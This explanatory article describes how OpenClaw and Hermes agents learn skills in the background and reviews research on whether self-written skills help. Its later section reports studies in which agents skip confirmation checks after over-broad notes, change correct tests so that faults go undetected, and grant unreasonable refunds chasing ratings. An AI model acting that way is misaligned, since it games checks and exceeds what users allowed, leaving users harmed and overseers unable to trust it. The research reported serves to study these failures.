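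The August notes contain one hint of a motive. They list work to make learned proposals "easier to discover and reuse", which suggests that users were overlooking the drafts. If so, a system that depended on approval would have learned very little. This is an inference that the maintainers did not make themselves.

### September: automatic edits without undo

OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* gathered each agent's learned skills into its own folder, whichever workspace the agent was using. This kept them separate from the skills the user had written in the workspace and gave the program a simple way to tell the two kinds apart.

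However, the background reviewer had also stopped using proposals in "auto" mode. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*, the reviewer edited learned skills with ordinary file tools, and OpenClaw neither scanned the result nor saved the earlier version. A user who disliked an edit had to recover the old file from a backup. The reviewer could also run shell commands, with the same approvals the original conversation required, and OpenClaw warned that the folder restriction did not confine those commands.

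By contrast, when the agent repaired a skill during a conversation, OpenClaw scanned the change and saved the information needed to undo it. Edits that the user might notice immediately therefore had more protection than those made later in the background. The September default also provided less protection than May's automatic mode, which scanned every change and which OpenClaw had recommended only for trusted workspaces.

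An unofficial guide to OpenClaw describes the same arrangement in version 2026.10.4, the stable version in mid-October. So for several weeks, the program learned by default and had no built-in undo for its background edits.

### October: undo replaces approval

The test version 2026.10.10-beta.1, published on October 15, corrected this. OpenClaw applied every learned change immediately, after saving the previous version so that the user could restore it. The release also removed proposals and the "propose" mode, so users could have either automatic learning with undo or no background learning.

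According to the unofficial guide, when people who had chosen "propose" upgraded and ran OpenClaw's repair command, it changed their setting to "off" without notifying them. It also moved their waiting proposals to an archive folder without installing any.

OpenClaw's official documentation confirms part of this account. It says that the repair command exports old proposals and removes the old settings, and that an earlier version of the command put the proposals in the same archive folder. It does not mention changing "propose" to "off", so that claim rests on the unofficial guide, which cites the project's code changes and the beta's notes.

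If the guide is right, the upgrade switched people who had asked to approve every lesson to the safer of the two remaining modes, so their agents did not start changing skills freely. But the parent would have kept correcting the agent, believing that the corrections were producing drafts, and no drafts would have appeared.

By late November, OpenClaw had brought back drafts. In the current "propose" mode, it again holds back what it has learned from a background review, but "auto" remains the default. The repair command now moves old proposals, including those in the archive folder, to the new drafts folder, where the user can review them.

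### What a background review does now

OpenClaw now counts model iterations across a whole conversation and queues a review when the count reaches ten. Suppose the Monday routine runs on a timer at seven and takes fifteen iterations, none of which count because OpenClaw excludes scheduled runs. At eight the parent complains that a message from the school was archived, and the agent spends four iterations finding and restoring it. That evening, in the same conversation, the agent spends six more on a question about train times. This brings the count to ten and queues a review that covers both exchanges. Under the July rules, neither exchange would have been long enough to trigger a review.

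The review starts after 30 seconds without activity. If the agent has changed a learned skill during the conversation, the count resets to zero, so OpenClaw doesn't use another model run on a lesson the agent may already have saved. Restarting OpenClaw also resets the count, so a lesson can be lost.

The reviewing model receives the conversation's history, including older turns, and one added instruction. In July, the history included only the latest turn. The provider can usually charge less for the repeated text because it has already processed it, but the review is still an extra model run and may need several requests.

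Under OpenClaw's instructions, the reviewer should change a skill only if the user will request that kind of task again and the next run would otherwise go wrong or repeat work. The evidence must be a correction to the agent's method, a method that worked after trial and error, or a fault in an existing learned skill. The reviewer should leave out personal facts, secrets, unresolved guesses, temporary failures, and details specific to one request.

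OpenClaw's reviewer is also told to expect no changes from most reviews. Hermes's reviewer has been told nearly the opposite, that a review that changed nothing was a missed opportunity. OpenClaw's wording should lead to fewer rules based on passing remarks, although a model still has to decide whether "the gym's invoices need no attention" is a lasting correction and how broadly it applies.

Each review makes at most one change. It can improve a learned skill, or create a new one if none covers the task. When two learned skills cover the same kind of task, it can merge them by adding to one and archiving the other.

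The reviewer can no longer use the shell or ordinary file tools. It receives the conversation's full list of tools but can run only skill_workshop, which manages learned skills. If it tries to send a message or run a command, it gets a reply that the tool is unavailable. Because every change goes through skill_workshop, the scanner again checks each one and rejects text with a critical fault, such as a password written into the instructions.

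### The three modes

In "auto" mode, a reviewed change takes effect immediately. In "propose" mode, the reviewer saves a draft with the skill's full text and a reason for the change. The agent never loads a draft as a skill. In "off" mode, no background reviews run.

OpenClaw doesn't announce drafts, so a user who chooses "propose" has to remember to look for them. In the browser interface, the user can compare a draft with the current skill and apply or discard it. The user can also type "/learn drafts" in a chat, and the agent will read all the waiting drafts together, suggest which to keep or combine, and ask before saving any. This is quicker, but the user relies on the agent's account of its own proposals.

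Once 50 drafts are waiting for one agent, reviews stop saving anything new. If a parent never opens the list, their agent will eventually stop learning in the background.

The modes apply to background work. In "propose" or "off", the agent can still create or update a learned skill without a draft when the user asks. The /learn command, which produced a proposal in July, now saves its result directly. OpenClaw also encourages the agent to fix faulty learned skills during a conversation, and doesn't list these repairs among the changes that "propose" or "off" prevents. A user who wants no learned changes can deny the agent access to skill_workshop.

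### Saved versions

Before each change, OpenClaw copies the whole skill, including its supporting files. It also records who made the change, when and why, and keeps the latest 500 records for each agent. The user can compare versions in the browser and restore any that remain. OpenClaw saves the current version before restoring an old one, so the user can also undo a restore.

OpenClaw keeps the newest ten versions of each skill. Suppose a review mistakenly adds "archive invoices" to a learned inbox skill. OpenClaw saves a copy from just before that edit, but after ten more changes it drops that copy, the last one without the mistake. The parent could still delete the bad line by hand, but could no longer restore the earlier version.

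When the user undoes a review, OpenClaw restores the skill to its state before the review's first change. If the review created the skill, OpenClaw archives it instead.

### Cleanup and the skill diet

Learned skills accumulate, and OpenClaw's developers have changed their minds about how to clear them out. In July, a maintenance command could identify overlapping skills but didn't merge them. The August release added a weekly review in which a model examined the whole collection. In September, OpenClaw dropped the rules that retired skills by age. The current version has an age rule again and no longer includes the weekly review.

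In "auto" mode, OpenClaw now archives a learned skill after 30 days without activity, which includes reading or changing the skill. The browser interface flags a skill after two idle weeks, and the user can restore an archived one at any time. Like Hermes's similar rule, this one is based on use rather than quality. Cleanup is off for agents that run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because OpenClaw can't detect which skills they have read.

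Skills also grow longer as the agent adds lessons, and the model has to read the whole SKILL.md each time it uses a skill. OpenClaw shortens long skills through a process called the "skill diet". Once a day, in "auto" mode, it picks one learned skill whose instructions exceed 12 kilobytes and which nobody has changed for a day. A model moves sections that only some runs need into separate reference files and tightens the remaining text, but it may not add rules.

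Suppose the inbox skill has grown to 20 kilobytes and includes a long section on school holidays. That section could move to a reference file, with an instruction in SKILL.md for when to open it. The warning about the school's no-reply address should stay in SKILL.md, because it applies every Monday and the agent might not open another file.

OpenClaw checks that it has copied the moved sections word for word, that every link works, and that SKILL.md has shrunk by at least 20%. A separate model call then compares the old and new versions rule by rule, checking for rules that the rewrite dropped, weakened, added, or put in a file the agent would not read when they matter. The model that did the rewrite can try once to repair any faults. If a second comparison finds a fault, OpenClaw keeps the original skill.

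This procedure is more careful than the one for adding a lesson, which requires no further check by a model. But the comparison can only show that the shorter skill matches the longer one, so if the original said "archive invoices", a successfully shortened version will too.

### Which skills stay under the user's control

OpenClaw's background learning edits only learned skills, not skills the user wrote in a workspace, skills installed from ClawHub, or skills that came with the program. Hermes's review can edit any skill it learns from. In the August release, OpenClaw's learning could still suggest an improvement to a user's own skill. The current documentation instead tells users to edit their own skills in place.

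This protects the parent's line "Do not send them" from a background edit. However, a correction to a hand-written skill has to go into a separate learned skill, which a later run might not load. Hermes's wider rule avoids this problem. If the learned skill had the same name as the parent's skill, the parent's version would take precedence, according to the unofficial guide's account of version 2026.10.4.

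Whether a skill counts as learned or hand-written depends on where it is kept, and only partly on who decided what it should do. If the parent asks in chat for a "morning-catchup" skill and the agent makes it through Skill Workshop, it counts as learned, even if the parent dictated every step. A learned skill that the parent later corrects by hand still counts as learned. Background reviews may change either one. To prevent them from changing a procedure, the parent has to save it with the hand-written skills.

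The rule also covers only background learning. During an ordinary conversation, the agent may have file tools that can access the user's own skills. OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool*, a September guide, told agents not to edit skills directly with these tools, but said that this instruction was only in the prompt and that the program could not yet enforce it.

A user can give an agent a list of permitted skills, and OpenClaw will hide any other hand-written skills from it. The list doesn't apply to learned skills. If the parent allows an agent to use only the Monday inbox skill, the agent can still load every skill it has learned until the parent archives those skills or turns Skill Workshop off.

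## Do self-written skills make agents better?

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both learn by default, which makes sense only if an agent usually does better with the skills it writes than without them. The result depends largely on what the agent knew when it wrote them. Agents that wrote skills before doing a task gained nothing in one set of tests and did worse in another. They usually improved when they wrote skills from work they had already done, though less than with good skills written by people. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with answers that a program can check, unlike most tasks in a family inbox.

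### How SkillsBench tests skills

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *SkillsBench*, a public set of tasks for measuring what skills add. They ran each task under different conditions and compared the success rates. In the "no skills" condition, the agent had only the task's instructions. With "curated" skills, it also had a folder of skills that people had selected and checked. With "self-generated" skills, the agent had to write its own.

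The tasks come from professional work. In one, the agent builds a pivot table from population and income data, and in another it compares hedge funds' regulatory filings. Most tasks would take a specialist at least an hour, and some more than four. The instructions never tell the agent which skill to use, and a curated skill can't contain the task's file names, its expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it. Reviewers confirmed that people had written the task instructions. They checked the skills only for accuracy and usefulness, so the curated skills weren't necessarily written entirely by people.

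Each run uses a new container, an isolated software environment that the benchmark deletes afterwards. When the agent stops, a test script checks the files it produced. In the first version of the benchmark, the run passed only if the files met every condition in the script. No model judges the work, so an agent can't pass by describing a result it didn't produce.

### Skills written before the work

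The first version, from February 2026, used 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness. Curated skills raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, from about 24% to 41%. Li and colleagues tested self-generated skills with five of the combinations, and the average pass rate fell by 1.3 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4 points and GPT-5.2 lost 5.6, while the other three models' pass rates changed little.

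By June, the benchmark had 87 tasks and results for 18 combinations. Curated skills added 16.6 points on average, almost the same as before. Self-generated skills, which Li and colleagues tested with three combinations, now did clear harm:

| Model and harness | No skills | Curated skills | Self-generated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
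| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

Both the tasks and the procedure changed between the two tests, so the bigger losses don't mean that newer models write worse skills. In February, the agent got an extra paragraph of instructions to write one to five skills and then solve the task with them. In the later test, the agent wrote skills in a separate step, with instructions not to solve the task during it.

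Curated skills didn't always help either. In the February results, they raised the pass rate by 51.9 points in healthcare and 17.8 in office work, but only 4.5 in software engineering, where the skills mostly duplicated the models' existing knowledge. On 16 of the 84 tasks, agents did worse with curated skills than without them. Li and colleagues found that some skills led agents to use a more complicated method than the task needed, or replaced a direct approach that would have worked.

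The longest skill documents also helped least. In the June results, the five tasks with the longest documents gained 0.7 points, while the groups with shorter ones gained between 14.5 and 21.5. Five tasks are too few to prove much, but the result supports OpenClaw's decision to shorten long skills.

These gains also come from unusually good skills. Li and colleagues scored public skills on a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. The average was 6.2, compared with 10.1 for the skills in the first version of the benchmark. A user who installs a typical skill from a registry should expect a gain of less than 16 points.

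### What the agent knew when it wrote them

In both versions, the agent could read the task's instructions before it wrote a skill. In the June test with Claude Code, it could also use the task's files and run programs. When asked to convert a 3D model to another file format, it produced a correct file in a temporary folder and checked it. But the run ended while it was still writing the skill, so it never submitted the answer. Li and colleagues didn't release the skill-writing sessions for Codex and Gemini CLI, so outsiders can't see how much those agents tried.

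So the agent could experiment, but it wrote the skill before the benchmark had tested any of its work. It had no user corrections or earlier attempts at the same kind of task to learn from.

To find out why the skills failed, Li and colleagues read the records of a few runs with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-generated skills. This explains why the skills didn't help, but not why scores fell 11 points below those of agents with no skills, since an unopened file can't mislead an agent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that measurement faults caused some of the failures. They say these faults don't affect the direction of the overall result, but the exact size of the loss is less certain.

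When agents did use their own skills, they sometimes relied on them too heavily. One task required the mass of a scanned object. The agent had written in its skill that the scan was in millimetres and included a script to convert the units. Both later runs used the script without checking the units and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this conversion. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption was at least defensible.

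The clearest success is no more encouraging, because the skill was written for one web page and would be useless on a different one. The page's contents jumped around as it loaded, and an agent had to fix it. The skill the agent wrote listed the page's faulty parts and the order in which to fix them. The agent passed every time with this skill and never with the curated one, which gave general advice.

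### Why learning from work is a different test

If the parent asked for a Monday inbox skill before the agent had seen any of the family's email, the agent could write sensible steps for archiving newsletters and summarising the rest. But it couldn't know that the school writes from a no-reply address until it archived a message from the school and the parent complained.

A skill written in advance mostly contains what the model already knows and could have used without a skill. The SkillsBench result applies when a user asks for a skill for a job the agent has never done. The agent can produce a convincing file in a minute, but on this evidence the file may be worse than having no skill. The result doesn't show that OpenClaw's and Hermes's background reviews are useless, because they start from a finished conversation, which can include failed attempts, a method that worked and the user's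 corrections.

### Skills from successful runs

*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li et al., 2026) tested skills that agents wrote after doing the work. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, compared their own agent, also called MUSE-Autoskill, with Codex, Claude Code and Hermes. All four used GPT-5.5, so differences in the scores came from the harnesses.

Lin and colleagues used 75 SkillsBench tasks. Each agent first attempted a task without skills. If this produced a usable successful run, the agent turned that run into a skill and attempted the same task five more times with the skill available. If it had no usable skill for a task, the task scored zero in the "own skills" results. They also used SkillLearnBench, which has 20 tasks with several versions of each, 100 in all, and so more closely resembles a routine that recurs with different details.

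| Agent | SkillsBench: none | Own skills | Curated skills | SkillLearnBench: none | Own skills | Human skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.0% | 53.4% | 59.7% | 43% | 48% | 72% |
| Codex | 44.8% | 47.5% | 57.6% | 39% | 40% | 68% |
| Claude Code | 42.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% | 33% | 37% | 63% |
| Hermes | 37.2% | not tested | 48.0% | 37% | not tested | 70% |

Every agent that wrote its own skills improved, whereas the scores of agents that wrote skills in advance had fallen. But the gains were 2 to 6 points on SkillsBench and 1 to 5 on SkillLearnBench. The agents attempted each SkillLearnBench version only once, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance. Skills written by people added about 30 points on the same benchmark, which is far too large a gain to be chance.

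MUSE-Autoskill wrote usable skills for 47 of the 75 SkillsBench tasks. On those 47, its success rate was 74.9% without skills, 81.2% with curated skills and 85.2% with its own. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that an agent's skills can surpass people's. However, these were tasks the agent could already do. Without skills, it solved the equivalent of 35.2 tasks both among the 47 (74.9%) and among all 75 (46.95%), so it solved practically none of the other 28. With curated skills, it solved the equivalent of 38.2 of the 47 tasks and 6.6 of the other 28, or about a quarter of them. Its own skills couldn't help with those 28 because it needed a success to learn from.

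The agent also used each skill on the same task that had produced it, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may exaggerate the benefit. None of the 50 skills they inspected contained the expected answers, but some included file names, folders or ranges of numbers from the original run. These details could make a skill fail on a new version of the task.

A skill written from one successful run can even make an agent less reliable at the same task. On a task to control the temperature in a simulated building, MUSE-Autoskill succeeded in 80% of runs without a skill and 20% with the skill it had written. The skill's method for choosing the controller's settings had worked in the original run, but small random differences in later runs sometimes led it to choose bad ones. For the parent, a comparable mistake would be a sorting rule that worked on one quiet Monday but might fail on busier days.

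Lin and colleagues also gave Hermes skills that other agents had written. With those from MUSE-Autoskill, its success rate on the 75 tasks rose from 37.2% to 51.9%, slightly above the 48.0% it reached with curated skills. With Codex's skills, it didn't improve. So Hermes can benefit from another agent's skills if they are good enough. But Lin and colleagues didn't test skills that Hermes had written for itself, so their results provide little evidence about its own learning.

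### Skills that a model checks

In daily use, an agent rarely has a test script to check whether a run succeeded. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) describes a system that tries to improve skills without one. SkillAxe runs the agent on a task with and without a skill, and a language model compares the results. The system also checks whether the skill's description fits the right tasks, whether the agent followed the instructions, and whether the skill covers the different ways of doing the job. A model then uses these findings to rewrite the skill.

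SkillAxe tries to work out whether a failure was the skill's fault or the agent's. For each rule in the skill, a model estimates how well the agent followed it (a) and how much of any failure was the skill's fault (f), both from 0 to 1. The skill's credit for that rule is

c = a + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

SkillAxe then multiplies the credit by the rule's clarity (g), also from 0 to 1, and averages the results, giving important rules more weight. Suppose a skill says "Use yellow background for assumptions" and the agent picks a pale yellow. With a = 0.7, f = 0.3 and g = 0.2, the credit is 0.91 and the rule scores 0.18, so SkillAxe makes the rule more specific. If the skill had given the exact colour code and the agent had picked the same pale yellow, then with a = 0.3, f = 0 and g = 1, the rule would score 1 and SkillAxe would not change it. Without this step, a system could keep rewriting good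 rules because an agent ignored them.

Gautam and colleagues tested SkillAxe on 77 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and two runs per task. The model wrote skills in advance, as in the February test, and SkillAxe then revised each skill once.

| Condition | Pass rate, benchmark's tests | Pass rate, model as judge | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 26.7% | 42.7% | 24.9% |
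| Self-written skills | 32.5% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| After SkillAxe | 41.6% | 54.5% | 27.3% |
| Curated skills | 51.9% | 62.3% | 46.0% |

Gautam and colleagues report that SkillAxe closed 47% to 67% of the gap between self-written and curated skills. The lower figure (9.1 of 19.4 points) comes from the benchmark's tests, and the higher one from a model that judged the finished files without seeing those tests. In the last column, SkillAxe closed only 11% of the gap between no skills and curated skills, and the gain of 2.4 points is well within the margin of error of about 8.

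The first and last columns both come from the benchmark's own tests. An average that includes partial credit should be at least as high as the share of complete successes, but here it is lower, so the pass rates must count some partial successes, or tasks that succeeded in only one of two runs, as full passes. SkillAxe probably helped agents get further with their tasks, but there is much less evidence that it helped them finish correctly.

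The breakdown of the pass rates fits this reading. The agent produced something to assess on 36 of the 77 tasks without skills, and on 56 with SkillAxe's skills. Among those tasks, the pass rate on the benchmark's tests was 57.1% in both cases. The skills seem to have helped the agent avoid crashes and find the right software, but done little for the quality of finished work. In the Monday inbox, a comparable lesson would be that the mail service rejects requests to archive two hundred messages at once. Knowing this would let the agent finish the job, but wouldn't help it recognise an important email.

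### What happened on SpreadsheetBench

The same researchers also tried SkillAxe on SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real spreadsheet problems. They built a library of skills from 200 of the problems and tested it on 50 others, so the agent couldn't succeed by repeating an old answer. The agent, Microsoft's Excel Copilot, could choose whether to open a skill.

The agent's pass rate rose from 16% without skills to 52% with either SkillAxe's refined library or an unrefined library of self-written skills. Refinement reduced the number of skills from 69 to 22, and the agent opened them more often.

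This is one of the best results for self-written skills, and it came without refinement. Many of Excel Copilot's failures had the same few causes. For example, it wrote formulas without making the spreadsheet recalculate them, and it pasted program code into cells as plain text. When one mistake affects many tasks, a single lesson can fix all of them, even if it came from a different task.

The gain is hard to attribute to the skills themselves, though. Gautam and colleagues report that the agent opened skills at a rate of 20% with the unrefined library. If this means a fifth of the test tasks, the agent opened a skill on about ten of them, too few to account for 18 extra passes. The list of skill names and descriptions may have given the agent useful hints, or something else may have differed between the conditions.

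### Skills from a series of related tasks

In SkillOS, Ouyang and colleagues trained one model to manage skills while another used them. They tested the system on 140 simulated household chores, and the managing model could revise the skills after each one. A parent's agent handles a slightly different inbox every Monday, so this test is closer to its work than one that repeats a single task.

| Model managing the skills | Success with a small working model (Qwen3-8B) | Success with a large working model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
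|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 66.4% |
| Small, untrained | 53.1% | 70.7% |
| Large, untrained | 50.7% | 79.3% |
| Small, trained | 61.2% | 80.2% |

Training made a large difference to the small managing model. As training went on, the model increasingly improved existing skills rather than adding new ones. Training on unrelated tasks led to a success rate of 57.3%, compared with 61.2% for training on related tasks. The model apparently had to be trained on how an edit affected similar tasks later.

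Hermes and OpenClaw manage skills with general models not trained for this, so the rows for untrained managers are the better comparison. With a large model in both roles, success rose by about 13 points, nearly as much as with the trained manager. This is good evidence that a capable model can learn useful procedures from its own work without special training.

The results are less promising for people who run small models at home. With the small working model, untrained managers added only 3 to 5 points, and the large manager did no better than the small one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a strong model may write skills that don't suit a weaker model. This problem could affect users who have a large commercial model write skills for a small model at home.

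The gains were also smaller outside the simulated household. On an online shopping test, SkillOS raised the success rate from 38.4% to 41.3% with the large working model, and from 9.8% to 16.5% with the small one.

SkillOS had no access to the true results while working through the test tasks. The working model judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the managing model used that judgement to decide what to save. So an agent can learn something from its own assessment. But simulated chores provide plenty of evidence for that assessment, such as whether the apple is in the fridge. An agent that has archived an email can't observe whether a parent would have wanted to read it.

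### Saving time and money

Skills can also make an agent faster or reduce its token use, even without raising its success rate. On the 47 tasks for which MUSE-Autoskill had written skills, using them cut the median time from 729 seconds to 435 and the median token use from 579,000 to 499,000. Claude Code's own skills also saved both time and tokens. Codex's skills cut its median time from 944 seconds to 423 but nearly tripled its token use, from 325,000 to 922,000, which would cost more for a user who pays by the token.

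Writing a skill also uses tokens, about 364,000 for MUSE-Autoskill. Lin and colleagues calculate that the agent recovers these after roughly three uses, but they compare its skills with curated ones, which use more tokens. Most users have no curated skill for their own routines. Compared with using no skill, a self-written skill saves about 80,000 tokens a run, so the agent needs five uses to break even, which takes a little over a month for a weekly routine.

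Learning by default uses more resources per useful skill than the successful reviews alone, because the agent also runs background reviews that find no lesson.

Curated skills had mixed effects on cost in the June version of SkillsBench. In OpenHands, an open-source harness, they cut the average cost of a run from $10.99 to $6.37 with Claude Opus 4.7 but raised it from $0.84 to $1.88 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models solved more tasks with the skills, and the average time across all 18 combinations of model and harness barely changed.

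SkillOS shortened the household chores slightly, from 21.1 steps to 18.9 with the small working model and from 17.7 to 14.8 with the large one. Fewer steps are an improvement only if the work is still right, because an agent can also finish sooner by skipping necessary steps, such as reading an invoice before archiving it.

### Measuring a skill on one person's tasks

*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test any single skill. The researchers work at Tessl, which runs a skill registry. Their software generates realistic tasks from a skill, each with input files and two scoring lists hidden from the agent. One list covers whether the agent achieved the goal, and the other covers whether it followed the skill's instructions. The agent does each task with and without the skill, and a model scores the results.

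One score measures how well an agent achieves the goal, and the other measures how well it follows the instructions. One of the paper's examples is a skill for updating old scripts, which requires the new script to take its password from a particular setting. An agent without the skill might produce a script that works but logs in another way, so it would score well on the goal and badly on the instructions. For a personal agent, the instructions can matter as much as the goal. A parent who has told an agent not to send its replies would be unhappy if it sent them, even if they were excellent.

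But this method can reward a mistaken skill. By default, the list of instructions comes from the skill, so if a learned skill includes the instruction "archive invoices", an agent that archives every invoice earns full marks for following it. The score for the goal would drop only if one of the invented tasks included an invoice that someone needed to see. SkillAxe has a similar weakness, and Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that a skill's rules can be clear and consistent even when its method is wrong. Shaposhnikov and colleagues recommend having a person review the tasks, and the parent is probably the only person who knows that the plumber's invoices matter.

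The parent could instead judge the skill by how Mondays turn out, but this would take too long. Suppose a skill raised the share of Mondays without a mistake from 80% to 90%. Detecting that difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 200 Mondays with the skill and 200 without, which is nearly eight years. By then the agent would have changed the skill many times.

Testing the skill on email from past Mondays would be quicker. The parent could save copies of the inbox from ten of them and note which messages belonged in the summary and which needed draft replies. The agent could then process each copy several times with the skill and several times without it, with no access to the real mailbox. This takes some work, but it would test the skill on the family's own email, including any plumber's invoices, and the parent could repeat the test whenever the skill changed.

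Hermes and OpenClaw get less complete feedback in ordinary use than agents get in the benchmarks, where every run is scored. A user's correction can be more useful than a test result because it explains what was wrong, but users can correct only the mistakes they notice.

None of these experiments followed one person's agent over months of changing requests. They measured success on particular tasks, so they would not have detected a skill that improved the inbox routine but made the agent behave worse elsewhere. For a parent, the best evidence supports keeping a lesson that came from a real correction and has worked on several later Mondays. It gives much less reason to trust a skill that the agent wrote before doing the job, or one based on a single successful run.

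## How can learning make an agent less predictable?

Even if a skill raises an agent's success rate, the agent may still surprise its user. An agent is predictable to a user if it handles the same request in the same circumstances as the user expects. The parent expects newsletters to go to the archive, school messages to go to the top of the summary, and replies to stay as drafts. If the agent does this on nine Mondays but sends a reply on the tenth, its success rate is high but the parent can't rely on it.

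Even an agent with fixed skills isn't fully predictable, because a model's output varies from run to run, a new model may interpret the same instructions differently, and websites change. Learning adds to this variation because it can also change the instructions from one week to the next. Even without an attacker, small changes from ordinary corrections, successes and notes can build up into drift, a gradual change in behaviour that nobody decided on.

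### One permission becomes a standing rule

The rule "archive invoices" is invented, but in *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of mistake. They had Claude models carry out 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. In one note, it wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

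The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with far more serious tasks, such as changing a payment, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus in 35% to 58%. Although the permission came from coding chores, it affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

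An agent can become less predictable by writing a note that is broader than what the user said, or by applying a narrow note too widely. Liang and colleagues illustrate the first error with an action that is right only in its original context, c₀. A full note records (act, c₀), while a shortened note records only "act". An agent that follows its notes exactly makes no mistakes with the full note, but with the shortened one its error rate is P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later tasks outside the original context. For example, if a user asks the agent to archive gym invoices and it records only "archive invoices", it will wrongly archive four of every ten invoices when the other six come from the gym.

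Of the 599 notes that Liang and colleagues examined, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. More careful notes would only partly solve the problem, because agents that received the original conversation instead of a note still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs.

Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to expose this fault. They also loaded the note every time, as OpenClaw and Hermes do with memory. An overly broad rule should do less damage in a skill, because the model opens a skill only for some tasks.

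Agents can also apply a learned procedure where it doesn't fit. In another of their experiments, agents spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, where the right repair was to update the test. Later they met correct tests that had caught real faults. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without notes. This happened in under 1% of runs when it had the full record of the earlier sessions instead of notes, so most of the harm came from condensing the experience into a rule.

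### A lucky success becomes a method

Suppose the agent once ignores the parent's instruction and replies directly to an urgent message about school pickup. The reply happens to be right, and the parent writes "great, thanks". The agent could conclude that the parent likes it to reply directly to urgent messages.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated customer service agent that stored its past actions along with customers' ratings, testing it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. In the logs, they found that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings.

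Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories of this kind for sales, service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven models. Several leading models chose the action with the best past ratings, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the models did so. The researchers designed the histories to encourage the bad shortcut, so the 60% figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The refund case is more worrying for a parent because a single event changed the agent's behaviour, with no gradual decline as a warning.

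### Corrections pull a skill in different directions

Each correction may be right for the case that prompted it and still conflict with the previous correction. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how a skill for answering questions about documents changed. One case led to a rule to keep units in answers, such as "10 mg". A later case led to a rule to drop units already present in the question, and another changed the treatment of currency. The agent's answer to the same question could therefore depend on which case it had seen most recently.

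Adding a rule for every exception doesn't solve this either. A spreadsheet skill in the same study grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including fixes for specific cells such as P6:Q6. Other edits overwrote useful parts of skills.

*Not Just Another AI Agent*, a software engineer's blog post, also collects complaints from Hermes users that several agents can make conflicting edits to one skill without anything detecting the conflict, and that a bad workaround can become more entrenched over time. One user said the agent "kept making the same mistakes" despite repeated training. The post is second-hand and includes no tests, so it shows that these problems may occur but not how often.

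Family members who share an agent may give it conflicting instructions. If one parent tells the agent to keep the football club's newsletter and the other tells it to archive all newsletters, the agent may change the skill every time one of them complains.

### New skills crowd out old ones

A learned skill can also affect unrelated requests, because it lengthens the list of descriptions the model chooses from.

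Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, took tasks from SkillsBench, kept the right skills installed, and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones from a public registry. Agents loaded 73.6% of the skills they needed with no additions, about 53% with 100, and only 27.4% with 1,000. The share of runs in which they loaded no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%, but they rarely loaded a wrong one.

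When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to choose skills, without doing the task, the models still found 73.9% of the right ones among 1,000 irrelevant skills. They had more difficulty when they also had to plan and carry out the work. Success rates fell less, from 51.6% to 38.6%, because capable models often managed without the skill, which can hide the problem. An agent that doesn't open the Monday skill may still write a reasonable summary, but it won't see the warning about the school's no-reply address.

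Most families will have fewer than a thousand skills, but the sample status report in Nous Research's guide lists 155, and the effect starts well below that. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1 to 30 skills and found that most of the loss came between one skill and ten. Again, when agents made mistakes, they usually failed to open any skill. They occasionally chose the wrong one when descriptions were broad and overlapping.

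In contrast, *Skill++* (2026) reports that as its library grew, a similar new skill often took the place of the one a task required. Both results can be right, because Liu and colleagues made sure that none of their additions duplicated a needed skill, whereas an agent that learns from one family's routines is likely to write several similar skills. If it learns "weekend-email" and "school-messages" after the parent has written "monday-inbox", it may open any of the three on Monday, or none. The parent could then see the Monday routine change even though nobody had edited the Monday skill.

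### Notes about itself change an agent's manner

An OpenClaw user has published an anecdote about an assistant that reviewed its own behaviour every night. The user had written this routine, which saved the assistant's observations about itself and loaded them the next morning. One night the assistant noted that its answers were too long, so it wrote shorter ones. Then it noted that these contained too little information, so it wrote longer ones. The swings grew, and within about three weeks the assistant was starting its answers with several sentences of clarification that nobody had asked for.

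The same user had also told the assistant to find two of its own habits to challenge every night. It produced two each time, whether or not anything had happened, and stopped inventing them after the user removed the quota. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that pressing an agent to find lessons, as one version of Hermes's review instructions did, can produce false lessons.

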